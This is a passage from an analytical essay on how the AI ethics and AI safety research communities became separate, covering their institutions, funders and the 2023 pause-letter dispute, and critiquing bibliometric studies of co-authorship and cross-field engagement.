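Governments discussed extinction much more after that. Price noted that by 2023 it had been discussed in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 still included rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing, as well as for the most capable general-purpose models, so legislators could evidently deal with both concerns in one law. The Act alone doesn't show whether they would have written stronger rules on hiring and policing if they had heard less about extinction.

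## How did AI ethics and AI safety become separate communities?

By the time the White House published its report in October 2016, people concerned with present harms and people concerned with superintelligence had begun to set up separate institutions. For years the two groups relied on different funders, read different work and recruited from different university departments, and many of them never met. No single dispute divided them, but a quarrel in spring 2023, after FLI published another open letter, made the division widely known.

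### Separate institutions

In July 2016 New York University hosted the AI Now symposium, on the social and economic effects of AI "in the Near Term". The White House helped to organise it. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts spent a day in private discussing inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, then joined a public evening session. Jason Furman, who chaired the President's Council of Economic Advisers, gave a speech, *Is This Time Different?* (2016), about whether AI would affect jobs differently from earlier machines.

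Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who then worked at Google, led the symposium and made AI Now a permanent institute at the university in 2017. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018) described it as the first university research centre devoted to AI's social significance. AI Now worked only on near-term concerns, which had been half of the 2015 agenda. Its themes included inequality in general, whereas Russell and colleagues had mostly discussed inequality resulting from automation.

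Researchers on algorithmic bias already had a network when FLI published its letter in January 2015. They had held their first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in December 2014. In February 2018 they started their own conference, now called FAccT, for lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists.

Russell had co-written the joint agenda, but the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he opened at Berkeley in August 2016, took up only part of it. The centre studies how a machine can serve people's preferences when nobody can write them out in full, a problem from the long-term half of the priorities document. Open Philanthropy gave the centre about $5.5 million, compared with the $7 million that FLI had divided among 37 projects. The founding investigators included Michael Wellman, who had won an FLI grant to study trading algorithms,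 so at least one researcher moved from near-term to long-term work.

AI companies also hired safety researchers, and both DeepMind and OpenAI had safety teams within a few years of the 2015 letter. But *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reported that the field still had no conference of its own. Safety researchers met at workshops attached to larger AI conferences, so they could meet other machine learning researchers but had less reason to meet the lawyers and sociologists who went to FAccT.

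### Attempts to hold both together

Some people founded institutions for both sets of concerns. Cambridge opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in October 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a charity that funds research in most subjects. Huw Price and Stephen Cave led the centre. Price later argued, against *Nature*'s editors, that extinction deserved attention, and Cave traced the fear of superintelligence partly to the history of intelligence testing. Russell led the Berkeley branch while running his own centre there.

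In February 2018, the same month as the first fairness conference, the AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held the first conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. The 2020 meeting included Cave's paper on intelligence and *Activism by the AI Community*, a CSER researcher's paper on how AI experts influence companies and governments. The activism paper described a single AI community that campaigned for ethics, social benefit and safety, and was "quite coherent" about some of its aims.

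An informed observer could therefore still see one community in early 2020, five years after the letter. But that observer worked at an organisation that had helped bring the two halves together. The coherence they saw was also mainly about getting companies and governments to take AI's military and social effects seriously, a goal that people who disagreed about superintelligence could easily share.

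These institutions gave the two communities a place to meet but changed little else. Researchers who presented papers at the joint conference in February still depended for the rest of the year on employers, funders and reviewers who mostly belonged to one community or the other.

### Ahmed's study of AI safety

In an April 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University examined how the AI safety community recruits people and decides what to believe. They described AI safety as an epistemic community, meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

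They began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums through his FTX Future Fund to causes linked with effective altruism. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had long known the community as tightly clustered but not mainstream, and wanted to see what it would do with so much money.

Ahmed described the method on episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*. The team first looked at the Future Fund to find out who worked on AI safety, and also examined the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The abstract of her talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists the four activities they analysed: community-building through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. In a related project, the team asked people who worked on alignment what they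 did each day and how they could tell whether they were making progress.

Ahmed and colleagues argued that these activities reinforce one another. A student might read *Superintelligence*, join a campus group, find a job through a specialised job board, and post research on a forum where the next student reads it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography and highlights its findings that the community shares jargon and relies heavily on trust and reputation. Such a community can work quickly, but its members may all make the same mistake.

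Ahmed and colleagues did not examine AI ethics in the same way, so they could not show that AI safety was the more insular community. They also started their search with Bankman-Fried's grants, which would tend to lead them to effective altruists. The study is largely a description of AI safety by members of the AI ethics community. Ahmed had previously worked at the AI Now Institute, and the paper appeared in the same special issue as Gebru and Torres's attack on the ideas behind AGI. Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that "AI ethics" was perhaps the right label for her own community.

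The description was not hostile to individuals, though. Ahmed said that most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest, and that treating ethics and safety as opposites had never made sense to her. The bankruptcy of Bankman-Fried's exchange in November 2022 also gave the team a severe test of whether the community depended on him. The Future Fund closed, but AI safety kept growing.

### Money and careers

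The two communities had different main funders, so a researcher who wanted to study both biased hiring software and superintelligence would probably have had to apply to each separately. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the work on AI safety because it wanted to prevent global catastrophes. When Gebru founded DAIR in 2021, she got money from foundations with a long record of supporting social justice, including Ford and MacArthur.

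The two communities were not completely separate, because researchers could take funding from the other side without realizing it. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors had used Future Fund grants to take a term off teaching. They treated the money like any other grant and did not look into the ideas behind it.

Career advice separated the communities more directly. 80,000 Hours recommended working on problems that were important, tractable and neglected. In Ahmed's summary, it told readers that everybody was working on ethics and nobody on safety from existential risk. If 1,000 people study bias and ten study the control of superintelligence, one more person adds 0.1 percent to the first group and 10 percent to the second. An adviser following this reasoning would send newcomers to safety even if they considered both problems equally important.

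By the same reasoning, the case for working on safety should weaken as more people join the field. Ahmed thought this had already happened, since large sums were going into a subject that its supporters still described as neglected.

The two communities also recruited people with different training. Ahmed found that most people in AI safety had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, and that some were philosophers. In *Views on AI aren’t binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) traced AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. They thought members of the two communities often talked past one another because many had never seriously engaged with the other community.

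Events at AI companies added resentment. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's research team on ethical AI. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models; she said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. Dario Amodei also left OpenAI in December 2020, partly over how to develop AI safely. In 2021 he and several former colleagues founded the AI company Anthropic, which attracted large investments. Bristow and colleagues reported a complaint among ethics researchers that companies had punished people for raising concerns about present harms and then spent heavily on the safety community's concerns.

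### Evidence and moral priorities

Members of the AI safety community posted much of their research on web forums, without peer review. Ahmed said that they built on one another's work very quickly because they thought the problem was urgent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes this as an intellectual ecosystem that avoided academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. In 2014, few AI researchers took superintelligence seriously, and a paper about it could have spent months in review before being rejected because of its subject. Posting on a forum avoided that delay, but most of the people judging the work there shared its assumptions.

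AI ethics researchers also had trouble with mainstream computing venues. Burrell and her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, put together the *First Monday* issue partly because researchers could not find a venue for papers about power in the AI industry. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had often called such papers too negative or too sweeping about the community. Both groups therefore believed that mainstream computer scientists were unwilling to listen to them, and both published elsewhere.

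The two communities also relied on different kinds of evidence. ProPublica's journalists could compare the defendants whom software had flagged as dangerous with those who later reoffended. AI safety researchers could not do this for machines that did not exist, so they used theoretical arguments, experiments on weaker systems and forecasts. A forecaster who gives many events a 70 percent chance of happening next year can later check whether about 70 percent of them happened, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance of extinction this way. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers objected to putting probabilities on catastrophes without evidence, while safety researchers thought their critics had dismissed those catastrophes without a sound argument.

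Bristow and colleagues also found a difference in moral priorities. They thought AI safety research mainly reflected utilitarian values, which give equal weight to everyone's welfare, including that of future generations. AI ethics research, in their view, was closer to egalitarianism or to prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to helping people who are badly off.

Suppose one project would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000, and another would certainly spare 10,000 poor people from wrongful arrest. With 8 billion people alive, the first would save 80,000 lives on average. A utilitarian would choose the first, and the case for it would be stronger if future people count. A prioritarian might choose the second, because it benefits people who are already badly off. Many ethics researchers would reject the comparison before weighing the moral question, because nobody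 knows how to measure a reduction of one in 100,000.

Moral values may therefore matter less than people's initial estimates of the risk. Bristow and colleagues considered disagreement about the likelihood of uncontrollable AI arguably one of the root differences between the communities. A prioritarian who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent would have a strong reason to work on preventing it, because extinction would kill the poor as well. Bristow and colleagues also warned that the two camps were partly stereotypes. Members of both supported many of the same rules and thought that technology companies usually failed to take responsibility seriously.

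### The pause letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable language model at the time, on March 14, 2023. Two weeks later, in the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they didn't do so quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter now has 31,810 signatures, nearly three times as many as the 2015 letter.

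FLI again put near-term and long-term concerns together. It asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, and whether they should automate all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. It called for new regulators, a system for auditing AI, liability for harm, more public money for technical safety research, and institutions to deal with economic and political disruption.

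The letter differed from its 2015 predecessor in two ways that made it harder for sceptics to sign. FLI had previously asked only for more research, but now it wanted companies to stop something they were doing. It also mentioned superhuman machines in the letter itself, whereas in 2015 it had mentioned them only in the attached paper. FLI still did not mention discrimination, more than six years after Crawford and Calo had written about it in *Nature*.

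FLI cited research from both communities to support its claim that AI could pose profound risks. The first two entries in its alphabetical list were *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, was at the centre of the dispute at Google. Its title refers to the way a language model strings together likely words without understanding them. Bender and her colleagues were worried that fluent text would make people believe there was a mind behind it, but FLI cited their paper in a letter about "powerful digital minds".

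### The reply

The four published their answer on March 31 through the DAIR Institute (2023). They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations and noted that they had already made those recommendations in their paper. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them and drew attention to the risks of imaginary machines. They blamed longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm.

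They argued that FLI had not addressed three harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They were right about workers and data, which FLI had left out. They overstated the omission of synthetic media, because FLI had mentioned propaganda and asked for ways to tell real material from artificial. FLI's only remark on power was that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions.

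In their policies, however, the two groups had more in common than the tone suggests:

| Subject | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Training more powerful systems | Stop for at least six months | No request for a pause; regulate companies' choices |
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | Always make it clear to people when they encounter it |
| Responsibility for harm | Legal liability | Make builders accountable for what their systems produce |
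| Outside scrutiny | Independent audits, certification and tracking of large computing resources | Compulsory disclosure of training data and model design |
| Who should decide | Independent experts oversee safety rules | People most affected, such as gig workers, artists and migrants, have a say |

A legislator could have combined most of these proposals in one bill. The two sides disagreed mainly about why the rules were necessary. Bender and colleagues objected to telling people they must adapt to AI, because companies chose to build it for profit and could choose differently. They also thought describing a language model as a mind shifted responsibility from its makers to the machine. In their view, FLI's letter therefore made accountability harder even where FLI asked for it.

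The letter's backers added to the distrust. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* described the Musk Foundation as a major donor to FLI. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the foundation gave FLI about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter benefited FLI's supporters, and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

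PC Gamer also reported that some early signatures were fake, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and of LeCun, and that FLI then began to verify new ones. Bristow and colleagues used the term "surprising validators" for people whose support carries weight because it is unexpected, and who can help opposing groups understand each other. LeCun had played something like this role when he did sign the 2015 letter, alongside Bostrom. Bristow and colleagues feared that as people divided more neatly into two camps, fewer could play that role.

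### One sentence on extinction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not mention any present harms or include any policy recommendations.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories to the AI extinction statement when it appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them, along with Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Norvig. It notes that no leaders from Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, had signed. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

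The organisers kept the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* so short for a practical reason. They explained in it that experts could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. A researcher who privately fears that AI could cause human extinction may keep quiet if she expects her colleagues to laugh, but she has less reason to once she sees their names on a public list.

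FLI made its 2015 letter acceptable to sceptics by leaving out superintelligence. The 2023 statement covered only extinction, so people who disagreed about a pause, regulation or present harms could still sign it. Famous people signed both. But while someone who worked mainly on discrimination could find her subject within the broad aims of the 2015 letter, she had no such reason to sign the 2023 statement.

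In its press release, the center did call it crucial to address the harms AI was already causing. Dan Hendrycks, its director, gave malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as examples, but not discrimination. The text that people signed did not include these assurances.

### Did the joint agenda affect the separation?

The timing partly supports the idea that the 2015 agenda provoked the split. Crawford complained about the money and conferences devoted to superintelligence in June 2016, less than two weeks before the AI Now symposium. But researchers on algorithmic bias had held their first workshop before FLI published the letter, so their community did not begin as a reaction to it. Joining the two subjects also probably did not provoke Crawford. She was objecting to the attention that superintelligence received, and a letter about superintelligence alone might have annoyed her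 at least as much.

The case that the agenda delayed the separation depends on people who worked with both communities. Calo advised on the priorities document, Wellman moved from FLI's near-term grants to Russell's centre, and Russell and Price both helped to lead the Leverhulme Centre. These connections may have made open conflict less likely for a while. But they involved few people, and the joint agenda didn't necessarily cause them. Price had co-founded CSER before the letter and might have wanted a broad research centre anyway.

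It may also be misleading to say that the two communities separated, because they may never have been one. In 2014, researchers on bias and people worried about superintelligence were already in separate networks with little contact. The 2015 agenda covered some subjects from each, but the two groups still had different jobs, funders and journals. Both then grew quickly. On this account, the agenda had little effect on whether they became separate.

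FLI published the names of the 2015 signatories, so researchers could help decide between these explanations by comparing them with people of similar seniority and specialism who did not sign. If the agenda delayed the separation, signatories should have written more papers with members of the other community than non-signatories did in the following years, and this difference should have shrunk by 2023. Even if researchers found this pattern, the signatories may have been more open to such work before they signed.

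FLI's competition offers a fairer comparison because reviewers ranked the proposals, and those just above and just below the funding line were probably similar in quality. If the near-term researchers who narrowly won later worked with AI safety researchers more often than those who narrowly lost, the grants probably contributed. FLI would have to share the reviewers' scores, and with only 37 winners the result would be very uncertain. The comparison would also measure the effect of the grants, not the letter. Emails and planning documents from the people who set up AI Now and the fairness conference would be better evidence of whether the agenda provoked anyone, if they were written before the quarrel of 2023 could affect those people's memories.

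## How separate are the two communities in published research?

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly had different funders and conferences, but they could still have written papers together or discussed each other's work. Roytburg and Miller used conference papers to study who writes with whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined whether papers in one field engage with the other. Both studies found a wide gap, though its size depends a good deal on how they assigned papers and people to each field.

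### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They drew up lists of 114 safety terms, such as "corrigibility" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "data privacy", and kept papers that matched at least one term. Many of the matching papers were unrelated, so the researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to discard those whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The researchers checked 120 of the model's decisions by hand and agreed with more than 90 percent of them.

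Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list. A paper that scored 1 was pure safety, a paper that scored 0 was pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. To study collaboration, they left out authors with only one paper in the collection, which reduced the network to 4,564 people.

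Their main measure is homophily, the share of co-author links that join members of the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara work on safety, and Dev, Ella and Finn work on ethics. Ana, Ben and Cara have all written papers with one another, which makes three links. Ella has written with Dev and with Finn, which makes two more. Cara and Dev have written a paper together, which makes the only link between the groups. Five of the six links are within a group, so homophily is 83 percent.

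Homophily for a single group is the share of links involving its members that stay within the group. Four links involve a safety researcher, and three of those stay within safety, or 75 percent. For ethics, it is two out of three, or 67 percent. Both figures are lower than the overall one because the link between Cara and Dev counts against both groups but only once in the total.

In the real co-authorship network, overall homophily was 83.1 percent, with 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics. Given how many links each side had, about 51 percent of links would have stayed within a group if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field. Roytburg and Miller also compared the network with versions that had shuffled labels or randomly rewired links, and found that chance was a very unlikely explanation.

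Some of the gap between 51 and 83 percent comes from the method, however, because the same papers determine both the links and the labels. If ten people write a paper about jailbreaks, it creates 45 links among them and moves all ten towards the safety label. Shuffling the labels breaks this relationship between links and labels, so the test can't distinguish a preference for colleagues in one's own field from the effect of labelling people by what they wrote together. A fairer test would label the two people on each link using only papers they had not written together.

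The study also built a network of papers, in which two papers are linked if they share an author. Homophily there was lower, at 71.2 percent. One person who writes a paper in each field links those two papers, even if their other authors have never met.

### What happened to the mixed authors?

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which does not fit their own count. Of the 4,564 people in the network, 27 percent were pure safety authors, 22 percent pure ethics authors and 51 percent mixed.

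The study does not explain how mixed authors entered the calculation, but the method can be roughly inferred from its figures. In a network with only two groups, the share of links that stay inside each group determines the overall share. If 73.5 percent of safety's links and 68.2 percent of ethics's links stay inside, the overall share must be 83.1 percent, which is what the study reports. The three figures for the paper network fit together in the same way. With a third group of mixed authors, they would match only by coincidence. The study therefore seems to have left mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a side.

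The study must have assigned each mixed author to a field, most likely the one whose terms they used more, because leaving them out would have removed every link between the fields. Cara and Dev's joint paper, for example, counts towards both their scores. If it is about safety, Dev has written on both subjects and is mixed; if it is about ethics, Cara is. If it uses terms from both lists, they both are. Without mixed authors, homophily would therefore be 100 percent, but almost 17 percent of the links in the study cross between the fields.

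The 83.1 percent figure then probably means that people who lean towards safety write mostly with each other, and likewise for ethics. This is a weaker claim than the one about exclusive focus. The figure would also change if mixed authors had their own group. In the small network, if Dev is mixed, only four of the six links join people with the same label, and homophily falls to 67 percent.

However, 51 percent is a poor estimate of how many people work across the divide, because an author can count as mixed on the basis of a single term. About 9 percent of authors with only one paper were mixed, and people who publish more have more chances to use a term from the other list. Someone with five papers on jailbreaks and one on detecting hate speech would count as mixed even if they had never worked with anyone in AI ethics.

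### Do the connections depend on a few people?

Researchers who have never worked together may still be linked by a shared co-author or a longer chain of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest such chains between safety and ethics authors. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0 percent of these chains, and the best-connected 5 percent were on 88.1 percent. Roytburg and Miller concluded that exchange between the fields was extremely fragile.

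The real network is only slightly more concentrated than the one the paper compares it with, which has shuffled labels. In the shuffled network, the top 1 percent were still on 52.9 percent of the chains between the two groups, and the top 5 percent were on 86.4 percent. A few prolific people connect the whole network, within the fields as well as between them.

Removing the 400 best-connected authors, nearly 9 percent of the network, raised homophily from 83.1 to 90.7 percent. This is better evidence that they matter, because it means they account for more than their share of the links between fields.

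Roytburg and Miller also measured how often a chain of at most five links connected two researchers. Such a chain existed for 23.6 percent of safety pairs, 15.0 percent of ethics pairs and 16.9 percent of pairs with one researcher from each field. With shuffled field labels, they would have expected 21.5 percent for the cross-field pairs, so the fields are somewhat separate. But an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to have a short chain to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. When chains could have up to seven links, the cross-field figure was only one percentage point below the average within the fields, a difference that could easily be chance. On this measure, AI safety looks like a fairly tight group and AI ethics like a looser one, with many short chains between them.

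### Four ways to treat the other field

Researchers can discuss the work of people they have never written with, so counting co-authorships leaves out some of the contact between the two communities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for that contact in the text of 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers were everything published since 2018 at FAccT and at the joint conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection of peer-reviewed work, 35 organisations (including MIRI, CSER and Anthropic) and some individual researchers. The safety papers include preprints, which Roytburg and Miller had excluded.

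They asked two questions about each paper. The first was how directly it engaged with the other field's positions, or with the tensions between the fields. The second was how far it integrated the concerns of both fields in a single framework. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered each on a scale from 1 to 4, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated 3 and 4 as high. The combinations gave them four modes of engagement:

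| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Total papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: does not take up the other field's positions | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence: includes both sets of concerns but avoids the disagreements | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Critical bridging: discusses the disagreements and looks for common ground | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
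| Radical confrontation: tries to discredit the other field | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

They left out 19 papers whose full text they couldn't find, so the 3,373 disengaged papers are 95.4 percent of the rest.

In a coexisting paper, Huang and colleagues used a public deliberation to decide how a language model should behave. They combined methods from both fields but said little about safety researchers' concerns. Varshney argued in a bridging paper that a model's values should come from the communities that will use it. Among the confrontational papers, one from the ethics field dismissed loss of control as "an extremely premature set of concerns", because AI would first have to work properly. Another, from the safety field, rejected the attempt to build machines that reason about ethics and asked for machines that are stable and safe.

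"Disengagement" is a misleading name for much of the largest group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but the model could score only the text of each paper. A paper that proposes a better measure of fairness and never mentions AI safety counts as disengaged, even if its authors would be willing to discuss safety in a different paper. The model was also told not to count shared topics as evidence of engagement, so an ethics paper about alignment could receive the lowest score. Researchers in most fields rarely discuss the positions of neighbouring fields, so it is hard to tell whether 95.4 percent is unusual without the same figure for another pair of fields.

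Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, while safety papers were about twice as likely to be coexisting or bridging. Forty percent of safety papers referred to ethics at least once, compared with 25 percent of ethics papers that referred to safety. Most of these references were brief. Among papers that made any reference to the other field, bridging was about equally common, at 4.8 percent for ethics and 5.4 percent for safety. Safety's larger share of bridging papers therefore seems to come mainly from safety papers mentioning ethics more often.

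This does not necessarily make safety researchers the more open-minded group. A safety paper that mentions fairness in one sentence and then ignores it avoids confrontation, but an ethics researcher may find that more frustrating than an argument. Published papers also leave out much of the safety community's criticism. For example, Yudkowsky voiced his to a journalist, and Soares posted his on a forum. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may miss debates on LessWrong and social media.

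### How far can the labels be trusted?

To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves rated the 172 papers that it had first put in one of the three rare modes and 100 that it had labeled disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Agreement was moderate at best, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration.

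The human raters then read the model's explanation wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their own rating if the explanation persuaded them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures are a weaker check than they look, because the raters had by then seen the model's explanations. Integration was the less reliable of the two ratings, and it alone separates bridging papers from confrontational ones, since both require high engagement. The counts of 59 bridging papers and 32 confrontational ones are therefore rough.

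The check on disengaged papers was also weak. If 1 percent of them were misclassified, that would be about 34 papers, more than the whole confrontational group, and a sample of 100 could easily include none of them. But the broad finding that few papers discuss the other field at length would still hold if the error were several times larger.

The choice of venues also affects both studies' results. Roytburg and Miller covered computing conferences, but lawyers and economists often publish in journals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included ethics papers on any subject if FAccT or its sister conference had accepted them, but selected safety papers largely by employer and by whether someone judged their subject to count as safety.

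Neither study can show whether the fields moved apart after 2015, because Roytburg and Miller's data begin in 2020 and the two ethics conferences began in 2018. The closest thing to an earlier baseline is a count of papers up to 2019 by Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*. They treated AI ethics and AI policy as branches of AI safety, put fairness among its technical problems, and listed the 2015 priorities document as a general survey of the field. So some researchers still used one name for all of this work in early 2020. But Juric and colleagues counted papers by topic and didn't check whether the people writing about fairness worked with those writing about value alignment.

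Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts from each year and found some evidence that the two fields' papers have since become more alike, mostly because safety papers moved towards ethics papers. They warned that AI writing tools may also be making all papers sound the same.

### Where the 2015 topics went

Near-term robustness and long-term control may have stayed together inside AI safety after 2015, while law, ethics and economics went elsewhere. This would be unsurprising, because the near-term and long-term halves of the priorities document shared four technical headings and little else. Alternatively, AI ethics may have inherited the near-term half of the agenda and AI safety the long-term half.

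The next table compares the 2015 topics with the categories in both studies. The numbers show how many papers one of the two authors, Gyevnár or Kasirzadeh, assigned to each category after reading the title and abstract. A paper could be in several categories, and nobody checked the assignments independently.

| Topic in 2015 | Half | Side and example in Roytburg and Miller's lists | Side and closest category in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
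|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Near-term | Ethics: "job automation" | Ethics: job loss and unequal wages (15) |
| Liability | Near-term | Ethics: "algorithmic accountability" | Ethics: gaps in liability and accountability (161) |
| Privacy | Near-term | Ethics: "data privacy" | Ethics: mass data collection (74) |
| Moral choices by machines | Near-term | Ethics: "machine ethics" | Ethics: poor decisions in moral dilemmas (50) |
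| Handing control back to a person | Near-term | Ethics: "meaningful human control" | Ethics: human involvement in high-stakes uses (76) |
| Coping with unfamiliar conditions | Near-term | Safety: "distributional shift" | Safety: working on unfamiliar inputs (217) |
| Verification | Both | Safety: "formal verification" | Safety: error bounds and formal verification (44) |
| Security | Both | Safety: "prompt injection" | Safety: training against attacks (131) |
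| Keeping the off switch usable | Long-term | Safety: "shutdown problem" | Safety: resistance to shutdown (34) |
| Self-improving systems | Long-term | No close term | Safety: recursive self-improvement (37) |
| Learning what people value | Long-term | Safety: "value misalignment" | Safety: learning human values from behaviour (122); ethics: asking people about their values (114) |

Most of the table fits the second possibility. The near-term topics from law, ethics and economics are on the ethics side, while near-term robustness is on the safety side, along with self-improvement and the off switch.

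Control is an exception because research on it has split between the two communities, while research on verification has stayed together. The 2015 agenda put the handover of control in a self-driving car and the off switch on a superintelligence under one heading, but the two problems had little in common technically, which makes the split less surprising.

AI ethics did not take over the economic part of the 2015 agenda. Jobs came first in the agenda's near-term half, but only 15 of the 3,555 papers in one collection were categorized under job loss. Economists have written about AI and work since then, but they publish in economics journals, which neither study covered.

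Discrimination, which had no heading in the 2015 agenda, became one of the main subjects of AI ethics but stayed almost entirely out of AI safety. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and 11 percent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Silva argued that the definition of safety determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. The study's own definitions put discrimination under ethics, so a low number is unsurprising, but safety researchers could still have tested whether a safeguard works equally well for Black users.

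### Robustness and values

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that methods for robustness, including resistance to attacks, appeared in 20 percent of disengaged papers but in none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers. At the disengaged papers' rate, about 12 of the bridging papers would have covered them. Their absence from bridging papers would be expected if the main division is between technical work and work on law and values.

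The scoring rules probably account for some of this. Under them, the model was not to count a paper as integrating the two fields just because it showed how a lack of robustness leads to discrimination. A paper on making face recognition work equally well in poor light for people of every skin colour would be useful to both fields, but it could still have been classed as disengaged if it didn't discuss the fields as such. Ethics papers do deal with attacks and jailbreaks.

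The two fields engaged with each other most often on value alignment. About 31 percent of bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning and 25 percent with learning rewards from people, compared with about 10 percent of disengaged papers in each case. Among confrontational papers, the shares were 31 and 38 percent. Safety researchers work on how to train a model on people's preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences to use. Some papers tried to answer both questions together. Others argued that no one could combine conflicting values into a single target.

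Value alignment was part of the agenda's long-term half in 2015, but training chatbots on people's ratings has made it a near-term problem too. This may be why ethics researchers took an interest in it, although the data don't show their reasons.

Technical training also seems to be related to the division. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who worked on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. The technical researchers tended to collaborate less across disciplines and to value research with human subjects less. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference for both communities, so their respondents were probably more open to collaboration than most researchers.

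It is less clear that near-term technical work and long-term control research stayed together, because the answer depends on how researchers define safety. The safety papers come from the collection used in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which treats AI safety as an extension of ordinary engineering safety. One of the collection's four clusters covers accuracy and resistance to noisy data in methods such as random forests, which combine many simple decision rules. People who work on these methods may have no interest in superintelligence. Silva put robustness for narrow or deployed models in a separate category, outside both safety and ethics, so under that definition the near-term technical work did not stay with long-term control.

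Roytburg and Miller's method could help settle this by measuring homophily between safety authors who write about robustness and those who write about control, a comparison neither study made. If homophily were close to what chance would produce, the technical halves would have stayed together in practice. If it were near 83 percent, AI safety would contain a division about as deep as the one between safety and ethics.

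## On what terms could the two sets of concerns be joined again?

The two fields' research does not divide neatly into near-term and long-term topics, so those terms may poorly describe what the communities disagree about. A plan to reunite the communities could then fail by addressing the wrong disagreement.

### Two labels and four questions

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the labels mix up several things: when a problem will arise, how advanced the AI behind it will be, how well anyone understands it, how much is at stake, and how long the effects will last. In a guide to careers in AI policy, for example, Miles Brundage called a problem near-term if society was already grappling with it and long-term if it would arise only with much more advanced AI or become much worse then, so AI-written propaganda counts as both.

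Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed asking about four dimensions separately:

- *Capabilities*: does the problem come from current AI or from much more advanced systems?
- *Impacts*: are the effects immediate or far in the future?
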